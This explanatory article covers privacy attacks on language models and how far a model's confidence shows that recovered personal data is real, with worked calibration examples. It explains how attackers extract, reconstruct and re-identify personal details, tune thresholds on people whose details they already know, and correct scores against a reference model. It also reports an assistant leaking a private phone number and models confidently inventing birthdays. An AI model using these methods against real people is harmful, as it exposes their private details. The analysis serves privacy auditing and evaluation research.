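# Does a language model's confidence show that it has recovered real personal information?

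## Privacy attacks on language models and what confidence means in them

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow a given run of words. Developers train such models on huge collections of documents, many of which contain names, addresses and phone numbers. Companies often fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a smaller private collection. A privacy attack uses the finished model to recover personal information, either from the training and fine-tuning documents or from a text that the attacker supplies. The attack produces a guess, and most attacks also give the guess a score.

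*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) gives the example sentence "John Doe lives in ____, England", with London and Liverpool among the candidates for the blank. Suppose an attacker finds this line in a file with the identifiers removed, and queries a model fine-tuned on the original file. In this made-up case, the model gives London 60%, Liverpool 30% and Leeds 10%. The 60% may reflect little about John Doe, though he may well live in London, because London is a likely word after "lives in" whoever the sentence is about. A model that never saw the file might rank it first too. The number is even less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model reveals its training data, at least until the auditor has seen what the model outputs for other names.

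### Four kinds of attack

In an extraction attack, the attacker starts with only access to the model. Lukas and colleagues define extraction as a game in which the attacker queries the model and submits a list of identifiers, no longer than the number of distinct identifiers in the training data. An entry is correct if it occurs anywhere in that data. The prompts can be almost empty. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave their models an email header with nothing after "From", "To" and "Subject", and collected the addresses the models produced.

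Reconstruction starts from a training text with an identifier missing, like the line about John Doe. The attack returns one candidate for the blank, which is correct if it matches the original. In the version by Lukas and colleagues, a public model first fills any other blanks in the sentence. The target model then generates many continuations, and a tagging program picks out the names or places in them. The attack puts each candidate into the blank, measures the probability the target model assigns to the whole sentence, and returns the candidate with the highest. If the attacker already has a list that contains the right answer, the attack only has to rank the candidates on it. Lukas and colleagues call this easier task "inference", but it is different from attribute inference.

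Other researchers change the definition slightly. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, prompt the model to repeat the masked text with the blanks filled in, and count a guess as correct if it contains the true identifier, ignoring capitalization. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, start from a person's name, with or without the redacted record, and try to recover that person's email address, city or date of birth.

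Attribute inference doesn't require the model to have memorized anything about the person. The attacker pastes in something the person wrote and asks for a detail that the text leaves out. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, mentions paying 28 for karak and snacks, and recalls watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. An attacker can deduce from this that the writer is in Qatar and about 28 to 33 years old. The standard of success is looser than in reconstruction. Makhlouf and colleagues accepted an age within five years of the truth and had another model grade free-text answers as precise, less precise or incorrect.

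Re-identification means naming the person behind a text or an account. The attack in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) starts with an unnamed person's profile and searches for a match in a large pool of candidates or on the open web. It returns one candidate or no answer. A guess is correct only if the candidate's profile and the original profile belong to the same person. If the pool does not contain that person, the right response is no answer.

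### Three standards of correctness

Format is the easiest standard to meet, because a string can look like an email address whether or not anyone receives mail there. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, 5,000 prompts per run and got an average of 1,632 distinct strings that looked like email addresses. Of these, 27 matched an address in the Enron emails, the part of the model's training data that they could check. Some of the others may be real addresses from elsewhere, so 27 is a lower bound, but counting every string with the right format would have made the leak look sixty times as large.

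A stricter standard is that the string exists, but this doesn't establish whose it is. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a 2025 incident in which Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp gave a user a private individual's phone number as the contact for a train company. The number met this standard because it was real, but it was the wrong answer to the user's question.

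The strictest standard requires the string to belong to the person the attacker asked about. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, were the first to separate memorisation from association. A model has memorised an email address if a passage from the training data makes it output the address. It can associate the address with its owner if a prompt written by the attacker, usually containing the owner's name, makes it output the address. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of each test. The prompt for memorisation copies the end of a real email, "Have a great day" followed by John Doe's name, while the prompt for association is "The email address of John Doe is". An attacker targeting a particular person seldom has the email needed for the first prompt, and so depends on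 association. Furukawa and Oprea accordingly count an attack as successful only when it links the detail to the right person.

A guess can meet even this standard without having come from the training data. Most Enron addresses consisted of the first name, a dot and the last name, so anyone who knows an employee's name can usually work out the address. Huang and colleagues excluded Enron's domain from their tests for that reason. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that a correct string is evidence of memorisation only if the prompt did not already contain most of it. They measure this overlap as the longest run of characters that the prompt and the target share, divided by the length of the target. Makhlouf and colleagues instead count a completed pattern as a leak, because a real person's contact details are exposed whether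 or not the model memorised them.

The disagreement is about which question to ask. The count by Makhlouf and colleagues is the relevant measure for the person whose address appears. The test by Luo and colleagues is better for a company that wants to know whether its training data leaked, because the attacker could have produced the same address without a model.

### Where the scores come from

If "London" is a single token, its score can simply be the probability that the model assigns to that token. Most identifiers run to several tokens, and then the attack has to score the whole string. For a candidate $C$ made of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that follows a prompt $S$, the log-likelihood is

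$$\ell(C \mid S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(c_t \mid S, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Scores for single tokens and for whole strings can rank candidates differently. In Furukawa and Oprea's example, a partial birthday "12/1" may look likelier than "12/3", even though the complete "12/31" is likelier than "12/11". Perplexity, $\exp(-\ell/n)$, averages the log-likelihood $\ell$ over the text's length $n$, so a long string is not penalized just for being long. Low perplexity means high likelihood.

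A high likelihood shows that a string fits the model's predictions, but not why. Furukawa and Oprea left New York City and Los Angeles out of their tests because the model predicted those cities for nearly every prompt before any fine-tuning. With an ordinary model, it is also hard to tell whether a sentence has a high likelihood because it is simple or because the training data repeated it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by training pairs of models on the same corpus, with made-up biographies and other texts inserted for only one model in each pair. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from never to 256 times.

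The 60% for London is normalised over the list of candidates. Suppose the model gives London a 6% probability of filling the blank, Liverpool 3% and Leeds 1%, with the other 90% spread over everything else that could follow. Dividing each of the three figures by their sum gives 60%, 30% and 10%, which keeps the order but makes each number ten times as large. Normalising this way assumes that the right answer is on the list. In the "inference" game of Lukas and colleagues it always is, because the rules require it. An attacker who guessed which candidates to list can't be sure of that.

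An attacker can also ask the model how confident it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that request a number from methods that infer confidence from hedging words. The numbers are less exact than they look. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B for its confidence on a standard set of film-review sentences. It gave only eight different values, and more than half the time it gave exactly 95%. With so few values, anyone who wants to keep only the confident answers has few cut-offs to choose from. Discarding 23.6% of the answers left 97.9% accuracy, and the next available cut-off, which brought accuracy above 98%, meant discarding 39.7%.

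An attacker can measure a model's confidence by agreement across samples, without asking the model for a number. The attacker asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples, so the score could only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A model that answers "London" for every name would score 100%.

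Lermen and colleagues also tried pairwise comparison. A model compares two proposed matches at a time, each pairing an unnamed profile with a candidate, and picks the more plausible one. A rating formula like those used for chess players then turns fifteen rounds of comparisons into a single ranking. The ranking puts the most plausible matches first but doesn't give any of them a probability, and all of them could be wrong. The method also needs many targets to compare, so it is no use against a single person.

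| Score | What the attacker needs from the model | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of output tokens | One |
| Likelihood or perplexity of a string | Probabilities of every token in the candidate | About one per candidate |
| Probability normalised over a list | The same, for every candidate on the list | About one per candidate |
| Stated number or label | Text only | One, or one extra |
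| Agreement across samples | Text only | One per sample |
| Pairwise comparison | Text only | About fifteen comparisons per match in the test by Lermen and colleagues |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts confidence methods by access and cost in much the same way, and adds a group that reads the model's internal states. An attacker needs the model itself to use these methods. Access to probabilities is less common than the research literature might suggest. Merdjanovska and colleagues name OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services that do not return them, so outsiders using those services have only the confidence numbers in the model's replies and repeated sampling. Outside access is usually called "black-box" whether or not it includes probabilities. Lukas and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can read the probability of every possible next token, and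 Makhlouf and colleagues use it for one who sees only text.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

In one of their tests Lermen and colleagues used an agent, a model that runs its own web searches. They gave it profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they knew, after removing names and links. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer 86 times. (The published figures leave one target unaccounted for.)

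Precision is the share of committed guesses that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of all targets that the attack gets right, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. The attack abstained on 86 targets, about a quarter of the total. Top-1 accuracy is the share of targets for which the first-ranked guess is right, and it equals recall here if abstentions count as misses. When an attack has to answer every time and every target has an answer to find, all three measures are equal.

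An attacker can use confidence to decide when to abstain, by setting a threshold and answering only when the score is above it. If the score tracks correctness, a higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%.

Some studies count a success even when the model's first guess is wrong. Makhlouf and colleagues also report top-3 accuracy, which counts "Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain" as correct for someone who lives in Qatar. Furukawa and Oprea report how often the right string is among the first 5, 25 or 50 candidates. An attacker with fifty possible birthdays has learned something but still doesn't know the birthday. Lukas and colleagues describe precision as a measure of the attacker's "confidence" that an extracted identifier is in the training data. But precision is calculated for a whole batch of guesses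 after someone has checked them against the truth, so it doesn't show which guesses are right.

### Two meanings of calibration

In most research on prediction, a score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that 80% of guesses given 80% confidence are right. Lermen and colleagues use "calibrate" more loosely, for the step that sets the threshold. Research on memorisation uses the term in a third sense, which is easy to mistake for the first.

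Meng and colleagues compute the loss $L$ of a text with a candidate in the blank, which is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, so that a lower loss means a likelier text. They compute the same quantity, $L_r$, with the model as it was before fine-tuning, which serves as the reference. The usual corrected score is then

$$\frac{L - L_r}{L_r},$$

and the lowest score wins. Go back to John Doe, and suppose that before fine-tuning the model gave London 6% and Liverpool 3%, just as it does now, but gave Leeds only 0.1%. Counting the blank alone, London and Liverpool score 0 and Leeds scores about −0.33. Leeds came last on raw probability and now comes first, because it is the only city that the private file made more likely.

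Furukawa and Oprea get a similar effect without the earlier model. They subtract the candidate's log-likelihood after a prompt that mentions nobody, such as "The date of birth is".

This correction, called reference calibration, can improve a ranking by discounting answers that the model would give for anyone, but it does not produce a probability. A score of −0.33 does not correspond to a rate of correct answers that could be checked, so an attack can be carefully calibrated in this sense without anyone knowing how often its top guess is right.

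## How to compare confidence with accuracy

The simplest check on an attack's confidence is to compare its average score with the share of its guesses that are correct. An attack with an average score of 60% passes if 60% of its guesses are correct. But scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low, so an attack can pass even if its scores are worthless. An attack can also fail badly even if its scores separate right guesses from wrong ones almost perfectly.

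### Three attacks with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical attacks each make 100 guesses and get 60 right. For now, we assume that every target has an answer to find and that no attack abstains.

| Attack | Fifty guesses at the higher score | Fifty guesses at the lower score | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, with 45 right | 0.30, with 15 right | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90, with 30 right | 0.30, with 30 right | 0.60 |
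| C | 0.99, with 50 right | 0.89, with 10 right | 0.94 |

Mean confidence equals accuracy for both A and B. But A's guesses at 0.90 are right 90% of the time, while B's are right 60% of the time at either score. Twenty of B's top fifty guesses are wrong, although their scores imply only five errors. C is overconfident by 34 points on average, and four out of five of its guesses at 0.89 are wrong. But all fifty of its guesses at 0.95 or above are right, so an attacker can keep those and discard the rest. This makes C the most dangerous of the three for the people whose information is being guessed, even though it is the only one whose mean confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

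A reliability diagram shows the difference by grouping guesses into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Both of A's points lie on the diagonal. B has one point 0.3 below the line and one 0.3 above, so the two gaps cancel out in its average.

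Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many guesses each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of guesses in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of guesses. With a separate bin for each score, A has an ECE of 0 and B has 0.30. For C it is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35.

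Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on the bins. If all of B's guesses go in one bin, its ECE drops to zero, because the calculation then compares only average confidence with overall accuracy. They also point out that a model can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. An attack that gave all 100 guesses a score of 0.60 would have an ECE of zero, but the scores would not help anyone decide which guesses to trust.

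The Brier score avoids that loophole. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better. A gets 0.15, and the attack that always gives 0.60 gets 0.24. B and C get nearly the same score, 0.33 and 0.32, although B's confidence scores contain no information and C's contain a lot. This is because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and C's good discrimination does not make up for its poor calibration. Changing C's 0.99 to 1 and its 0.89 to 0.2 fixes the calibration and lowers its Brier score to 0.08, the best of all.

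AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right guess has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Attack A produces 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong guess. The right guess scores higher in 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. B's AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, and C's is 0.92.

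| Measure | What it can settle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Whether the scores are too high or too low overall | 0 | 0 | +0.34 |
| ECE | Whether a score can be read as a rate of correct answers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | How good the scores are as probabilities, all things together | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | Whether right guesses tend to score higher than wrong ones | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
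| Precision at a threshold | How many of the guesses an attacker acts on are right | 90% at 0.90 | 60% at 0.90 | 100% at 0.95 |

Recall at those thresholds is 45%, 30% and 50%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. That is reasonable for someone who gets a single answer with a confidence score and has to decide whether to believe it. But an attacker can often test the scores first. One who tries attack C on a hundred people whose details they already know will learn that 0.99 is reliable and 0.89 is not, after which the miscalibration hardly matters. (Conformal methods use solved cases in a similar way, to build ambiguity sets.) AUROC and precision at a high threshold therefore matter more than ECE for judging how much harm an attack could do, though ECE matters more for deciding whether to believe a particular accusation.

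Real models often look like C. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on seven standard question sets. Average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, so the confidence scores ranked answers fairly well, but average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. On one set of trivia questions, the small model Gemma 3 4B was right 53% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.41.

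### Ten guesses in a bin

These numbers are estimates, and privacy experiments often have few guesses at the highest scores. Suppose a bin holds ten guesses at 90% confidence and nine are right. The 95% Wilson interval for the true accuracy runs from 60% to 98%, so the attack could be badly overconfident even though its observed accuracy matches its confidence. With 90 right out of 100, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%.

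Perfect records need the same caution. Attack C got all fifty guesses right, but its true accuracy could still be 93%, or about one wrong answer in fourteen. An attacker would need about 380 guesses, all correct, for the lower end of the interval to reach 99%.

Small bins also inflate ECE. The formula takes absolute differences, so chance deviations add up instead of canceling out. With ten guesses at 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated attack would show an average gap of 11 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in that bin. An ECE of 0.10 from a few dozen guesses is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and any study meant to show miscalibration should report the number of guesses in each bin.

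### A list without the right answer

Some errors come from how an attack computes its score. Suppose an attacker lists three cities where someone might live, and the true city is not among them. The model gives the three cities probabilities of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, and the other 99.5% goes to continuations not on the list. Dividing each city's probability by their total of 0.005 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the attack assigns 60% confidence to a wrong city.

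Normalising is still popular because it helps when the list of candidate answers is complete. Xie and colleagues found that it raised AUROC by up to 33% compared with raw probabilities in classification tasks where the labels were fixed and one of them was always right. When attackers make their own list, the normalised score does not show whether the right answer is on it.

Recent models built to choose from lists can also give confident answers when every option is wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", which take a list of options and return only a probability for each. When no option was correct, Jev and Liquid d1 still answered every time, with mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the model and the task. The third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse.

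In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions about videos and left everything else unchanged. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the problem in 1.4% of cases on one benchmark, and five of the ten models tested never did. Adding "None of the above" to the list raised Gemini's figure to 60.6%, but the other nine models chose it only 3% to 41% of the time. With that option present, their confidence stayed close to its level when the right answer was available. Video questions are very different from home addresses, but in both cases probabilities calculated over a list of options add up to 100% even if the correct answer isn't on the list.

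Offering "none of these" doesn't automatically solve the problem for text either. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format, but that replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

The raw total, 0.005 in the example, shows how little of the model's probability the list covers. A low total is only a warning sign, because a model can also spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer. It also helps to know how often the list includes the right answer. Meng and colleagues report this share separately from top-1 accuracy, which cannot exceed it. If the true name is among the candidates for 40% of blanks, no ranking method can be right more than 40% of the time.

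Lists with more than one right answer cause the opposite problem. Normalised scores must add up to 1, so if a person has two email addresses, a higher score for one leaves less for the other. In Munot's tests on lists with several correct options, the best-scoring correct option got 55 to 74 points more than the worst-scoring one on average. Of the lists where the model ranked every correct option above every wrong one, 28% to 50% still contained a correct option with less than an equal share of the probability. A low score for a second address is therefore poor evidence that the address is wrong.

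### Long and short identifiers

Length also distorts confidence scores, because each extra token can only lower the probability of the whole string. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a three-token surname scores 0.51 and a twelve-token street address scores 0.07. A single threshold between these scores would accept the surname and reject the address, even though the model is equally confident in each token of both.

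Perplexity is meant to prevent this, but averaging over the length can reverse the bias. Suppose the three tokens of a person's name in an email address each have a probability of 0.2, and the five tokens of a company's domain each have a probability of 0.99. Including the domain raises the typical (geometric mean) probability per token from 0.20 to 0.54 without adding any evidence about the person.

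Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found both biases in Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and arithmetic. Longer outputs got lower confidence when it was measured by total probability and higher confidence when it was measured by perplexity. To correct for length, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the output's length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one.

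Correcting confidence scores for length can discard useful information when longer answers really are worse. *TokUR* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems, averaging by length lowered AUROC for two methods, and that trusting shorter answers more did about as well as established confidence scores. Identifiers differ from chains of reasoning, since a long street address is not a sign that the model has made a mistake. The safest comparison is between candidates of the same kind and length. However, attackers rarely know the length of a masked identifier, and Meng and colleagues raise this objection to the way Lukas and colleagues fill the other blanks in a sentence.

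The same answer can also take several forms, such as "12/31" and "31 December" for a birthday, and each form gets only part of the model's probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure agreement regardless of wording. They sample fifty responses, group those with the same meaning, and use the share of responses in the largest group as the confidence.

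### When many targets have no answer to find

In the three invented attacks, the right answer was available for every target. In practice, the person behind an anonymous account may not be in the attacker's pool, and a masked name may not be in the model's training data. The base rate $p$ is the share of targets for whom the right answer is available.

Suppose an attacker has $N$ targets, of whom $pN$ are matchable. Among those, the attack names a share $r$ rightly and a share $w$ wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Among the $(1-p)N$ who have no match, it names somebody anyway for a share $f$, and every one of those names is wrong. The right names number $Npr$ and the wrong ones $Npw + N(1-p)f$. Dividing the right names by all names, $N$ cancels:

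$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + pw + (1-p)f}.$$

Let $r$ = 0.50, $w$ = 0.02 and $f$ = 0.05, which sounds like a careful attack. With 10,000 targets it does the following.

| Base rate $p$ | Right names | Wrong names for matchable targets | Names for targets with no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 20 | 450 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2 | 495 | 9% |

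The attack and its method of scoring guesses are the same in every row. If its confidence averaged 96% on the guesses it made, it was calibrated in the first row and wildly overconfident in the last. Calibration therefore depends on both the attack and the set of targets. Lermen and colleagues measured 90% precision on Hacker News users, but they chose users whose identities they knew, so that figure applies to $p$ = 1. It can't be assumed to hold for a forum where most people are untraceable, which is why some re-identification experiments vary the base rate.

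A stricter threshold helps, but it has to cut $f$ drastically. To reach 90% precision at $p$ = 0.01 with $r$ and $w$ unchanged, the attack could name somebody for only about one in 2,800 people with no match. Few tests could confirm a rate that low. If a researcher tried 300 unmatchable targets and saw no false names, the 95% interval for $f$ would still extend to a little over 1%, so precision could be as low as 28%. The formula also assumes that $r$, $w$ and $f$ don't change with $p$. They may, since people who leave no public trace probably differ from those who do.

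### Why a calibrated model makes up birthdays

A model can also give wrong answers about real people without being miscalibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Each reply looks like recovered information on its own, and only the disagreement between them shows that it isn't.

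Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already offered a statistical explanation. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A classical method, Good–Turing, estimates the chance that the next mention of such a fact will be of one not yet in the training data. The estimate is the share of mentions in the data whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is a fifth, the next mention has about a one-in-five chance of being of a new fact.

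A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, should reflect this. If it is calibrated, it has to leave at least roughly that much probability for statements it has not seen. But it has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. So nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Under an assumption of regularity, which says roughly that no unseen statement is a better bet than any other, Kalai and Vempala prove that with probability of at least 99% over training sets,

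$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here MF is the share of facts seen once, and Mis measures miscalibration. The third term is tiny for statements with a huge number of false versions, such as a full account of who ate what, where and why. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 0.82 and cancels almost all of the bound.

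The 2025 version fixes that. It also adds questions and the option to answer "I don't know". Let sr be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and $N$ the number of training examples. Then, again with probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

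where $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays 2/$E$ is only 0.005. If 20% of birthdays appear once and the data hold a hundred million examples, a calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, about the size of a modest private collection, the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound is close to useless.

The bound concerns calibrated base models, and $\delta$ enters with a minus sign, so a model that never errs on such facts must be miscalibrated in the sense that Kalai and colleagues use. They point out that such a model is easy to build by having it look up a fixed set of questions in a database and answer "I don't know" to everything else. Errors alone do not prove miscalibration, because the theorem implies that a calibrated base model must make them.

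The bound's definition of calibration also differs from the usual one for guesses. It compares the total probability that the model and the training distribution each give to the answers the model rates above a certain probability. The bound doesn't imply that the model gives a wrong birthday a high probability. For a stranger's birthday, an ideal model would give each of the 365 days about 0.3%. Its top guess would be wrong 364 times out of 365, and its confidence would be exactly right. Someone who sees only the reply "15 June" can't tell whether the model gave that date 0.3% or 99%.

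The bound uses facts seen once to estimate how many people are missing from the data, and the errors it predicts are about those people. It therefore also doesn't imply that a model will get a fact wrong if it saw that fact only once. Only experiments can show whether a model has memorised such a fact and can recover it. Many personal details also aren't arbitrary. Work email addresses like Enron's follow a rule, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

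Later work supports the general relationship between once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination more than the exact numbers. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, described this relationship qualitatively because the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without one of the regularity assumptions, the original bound becomes uninformative once the training set is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

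### What post-training does to confidence

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training could remove many confident falsehoods, but that the usual tests reward them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. On these, "I don't know" gets no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model scores best by always guessing.

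"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence target $t$, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $c$ then has an expected score of $c - (1-c)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. At $t$ = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Studies that rank privacy attacks by top-1 accuracy alone have the same flaw as benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers, because an attack never scores lower for guessing a name than for abstaining.

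There is good evidence that post-training also makes the scores themselves less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and assistant versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. The base models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10. In their normal chat format, the assistants had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42, even though they answered more questions correctly. Post-training itself caused most of the increase, and the chat format caused a little.

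Asking the assistants for a percentage did not help: their ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71. That test asked about all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, so it mostly detected models that expressed confidence in everything. It is harsher than a test of top guesses only, but it matches what an attacker does when asking a model to rate each name on a list.

The type of post-training affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a base model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely would improve its predictions of the text, so training should already have made such an easy correction. The same reasoning applies to any training that imitates text, including supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't apply to reinforcement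 learning, which rewards answers for being correct or preferred, regardless of their frequency. In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models which answered directly were nearly always well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, while assistants were often overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the version trained on preferences between pairs of answers was clearly worse calibrated than the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

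Experiments that apply the training directly support this. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and gave it supervised fine-tuning on the kinds of question in their tests. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. More reinforcement learning made the confidence less reliable. In a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, reported in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning pushed average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and left almost no variation between answers, which makes the scores of little use for setting a threshold.

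Reasoning before answering can also break calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics. The most common answer across samples was almost always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next one. When models state their confidence as a number, they are overconfident instead. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), even after training meant to improve calibration, average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while accuracy was 39.1% lower.

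Training can reduce overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that was confidently wrong before training and uncertain when wrong afterwards, with no loss of accuracy. The paper also gives evidence that the model already contained the information it needed to do this. Because overconfidence can change with training, an auditor has to test the particular model under attack. Its developer has probably not published calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

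This suggests that confidence may be more reliable in a privacy attack on a fine-tuned model than in one on a commercial assistant. A company that fine-tunes a model on private emails normally uses supervised training, which doesn't necessarily make the token probabilities less accurate. A commercial assistant has been through reinforcement learning, and an attacker usually sees only its words, not its token probabilities. But Xie and colleagues measured their improvement on the same kinds of question they had trained on, and all of these studies used exams, trivia or mathematics. They are a reason to distrust an assistant that claims 95% confidence in someone's home city, but they don't show how far off that number is.

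### The same answer with a different score

A model's stated confidence in an answer can change substantially depending on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other the user supplied it. On average, the models rated answers presented as their own 18 points higher when they stated a percentage and 27 points higher when they chose from words such as "low" and "very high". The effect on percentages ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. An attacker who asks an assistant "How sure are you?" right after its guess is using the first version, which inflates the score.

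Position on a list can matter even more. Munot gave the three decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should get 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for the other two, which picked the first copy in at least 76% of cases. A candidate's score could therefore depend on where the attacker put the name in the list. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the scores would reduce this problem but would require more queries.

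The surrounding text can mislead a model while its confidence stays high. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models read long reports on cyberattacks and extract the hacker groups, software flaws and techniques involved. The models' stated confidence averaged 80 to 90 or more out of 100, but only 5% to 32% of the items they extracted were correct. GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, gave a similar result. The scoring was strict because it counted only each report's main items. A second round of checking reduced the calibration error of one score, agreement across samples, in five of six groups. Only about 1% of the wrong items were invented. Most were real names that the report mentioned in connection with something else, much as the WhatsApp assistant gave a real phone number that belonged to the wrong party.

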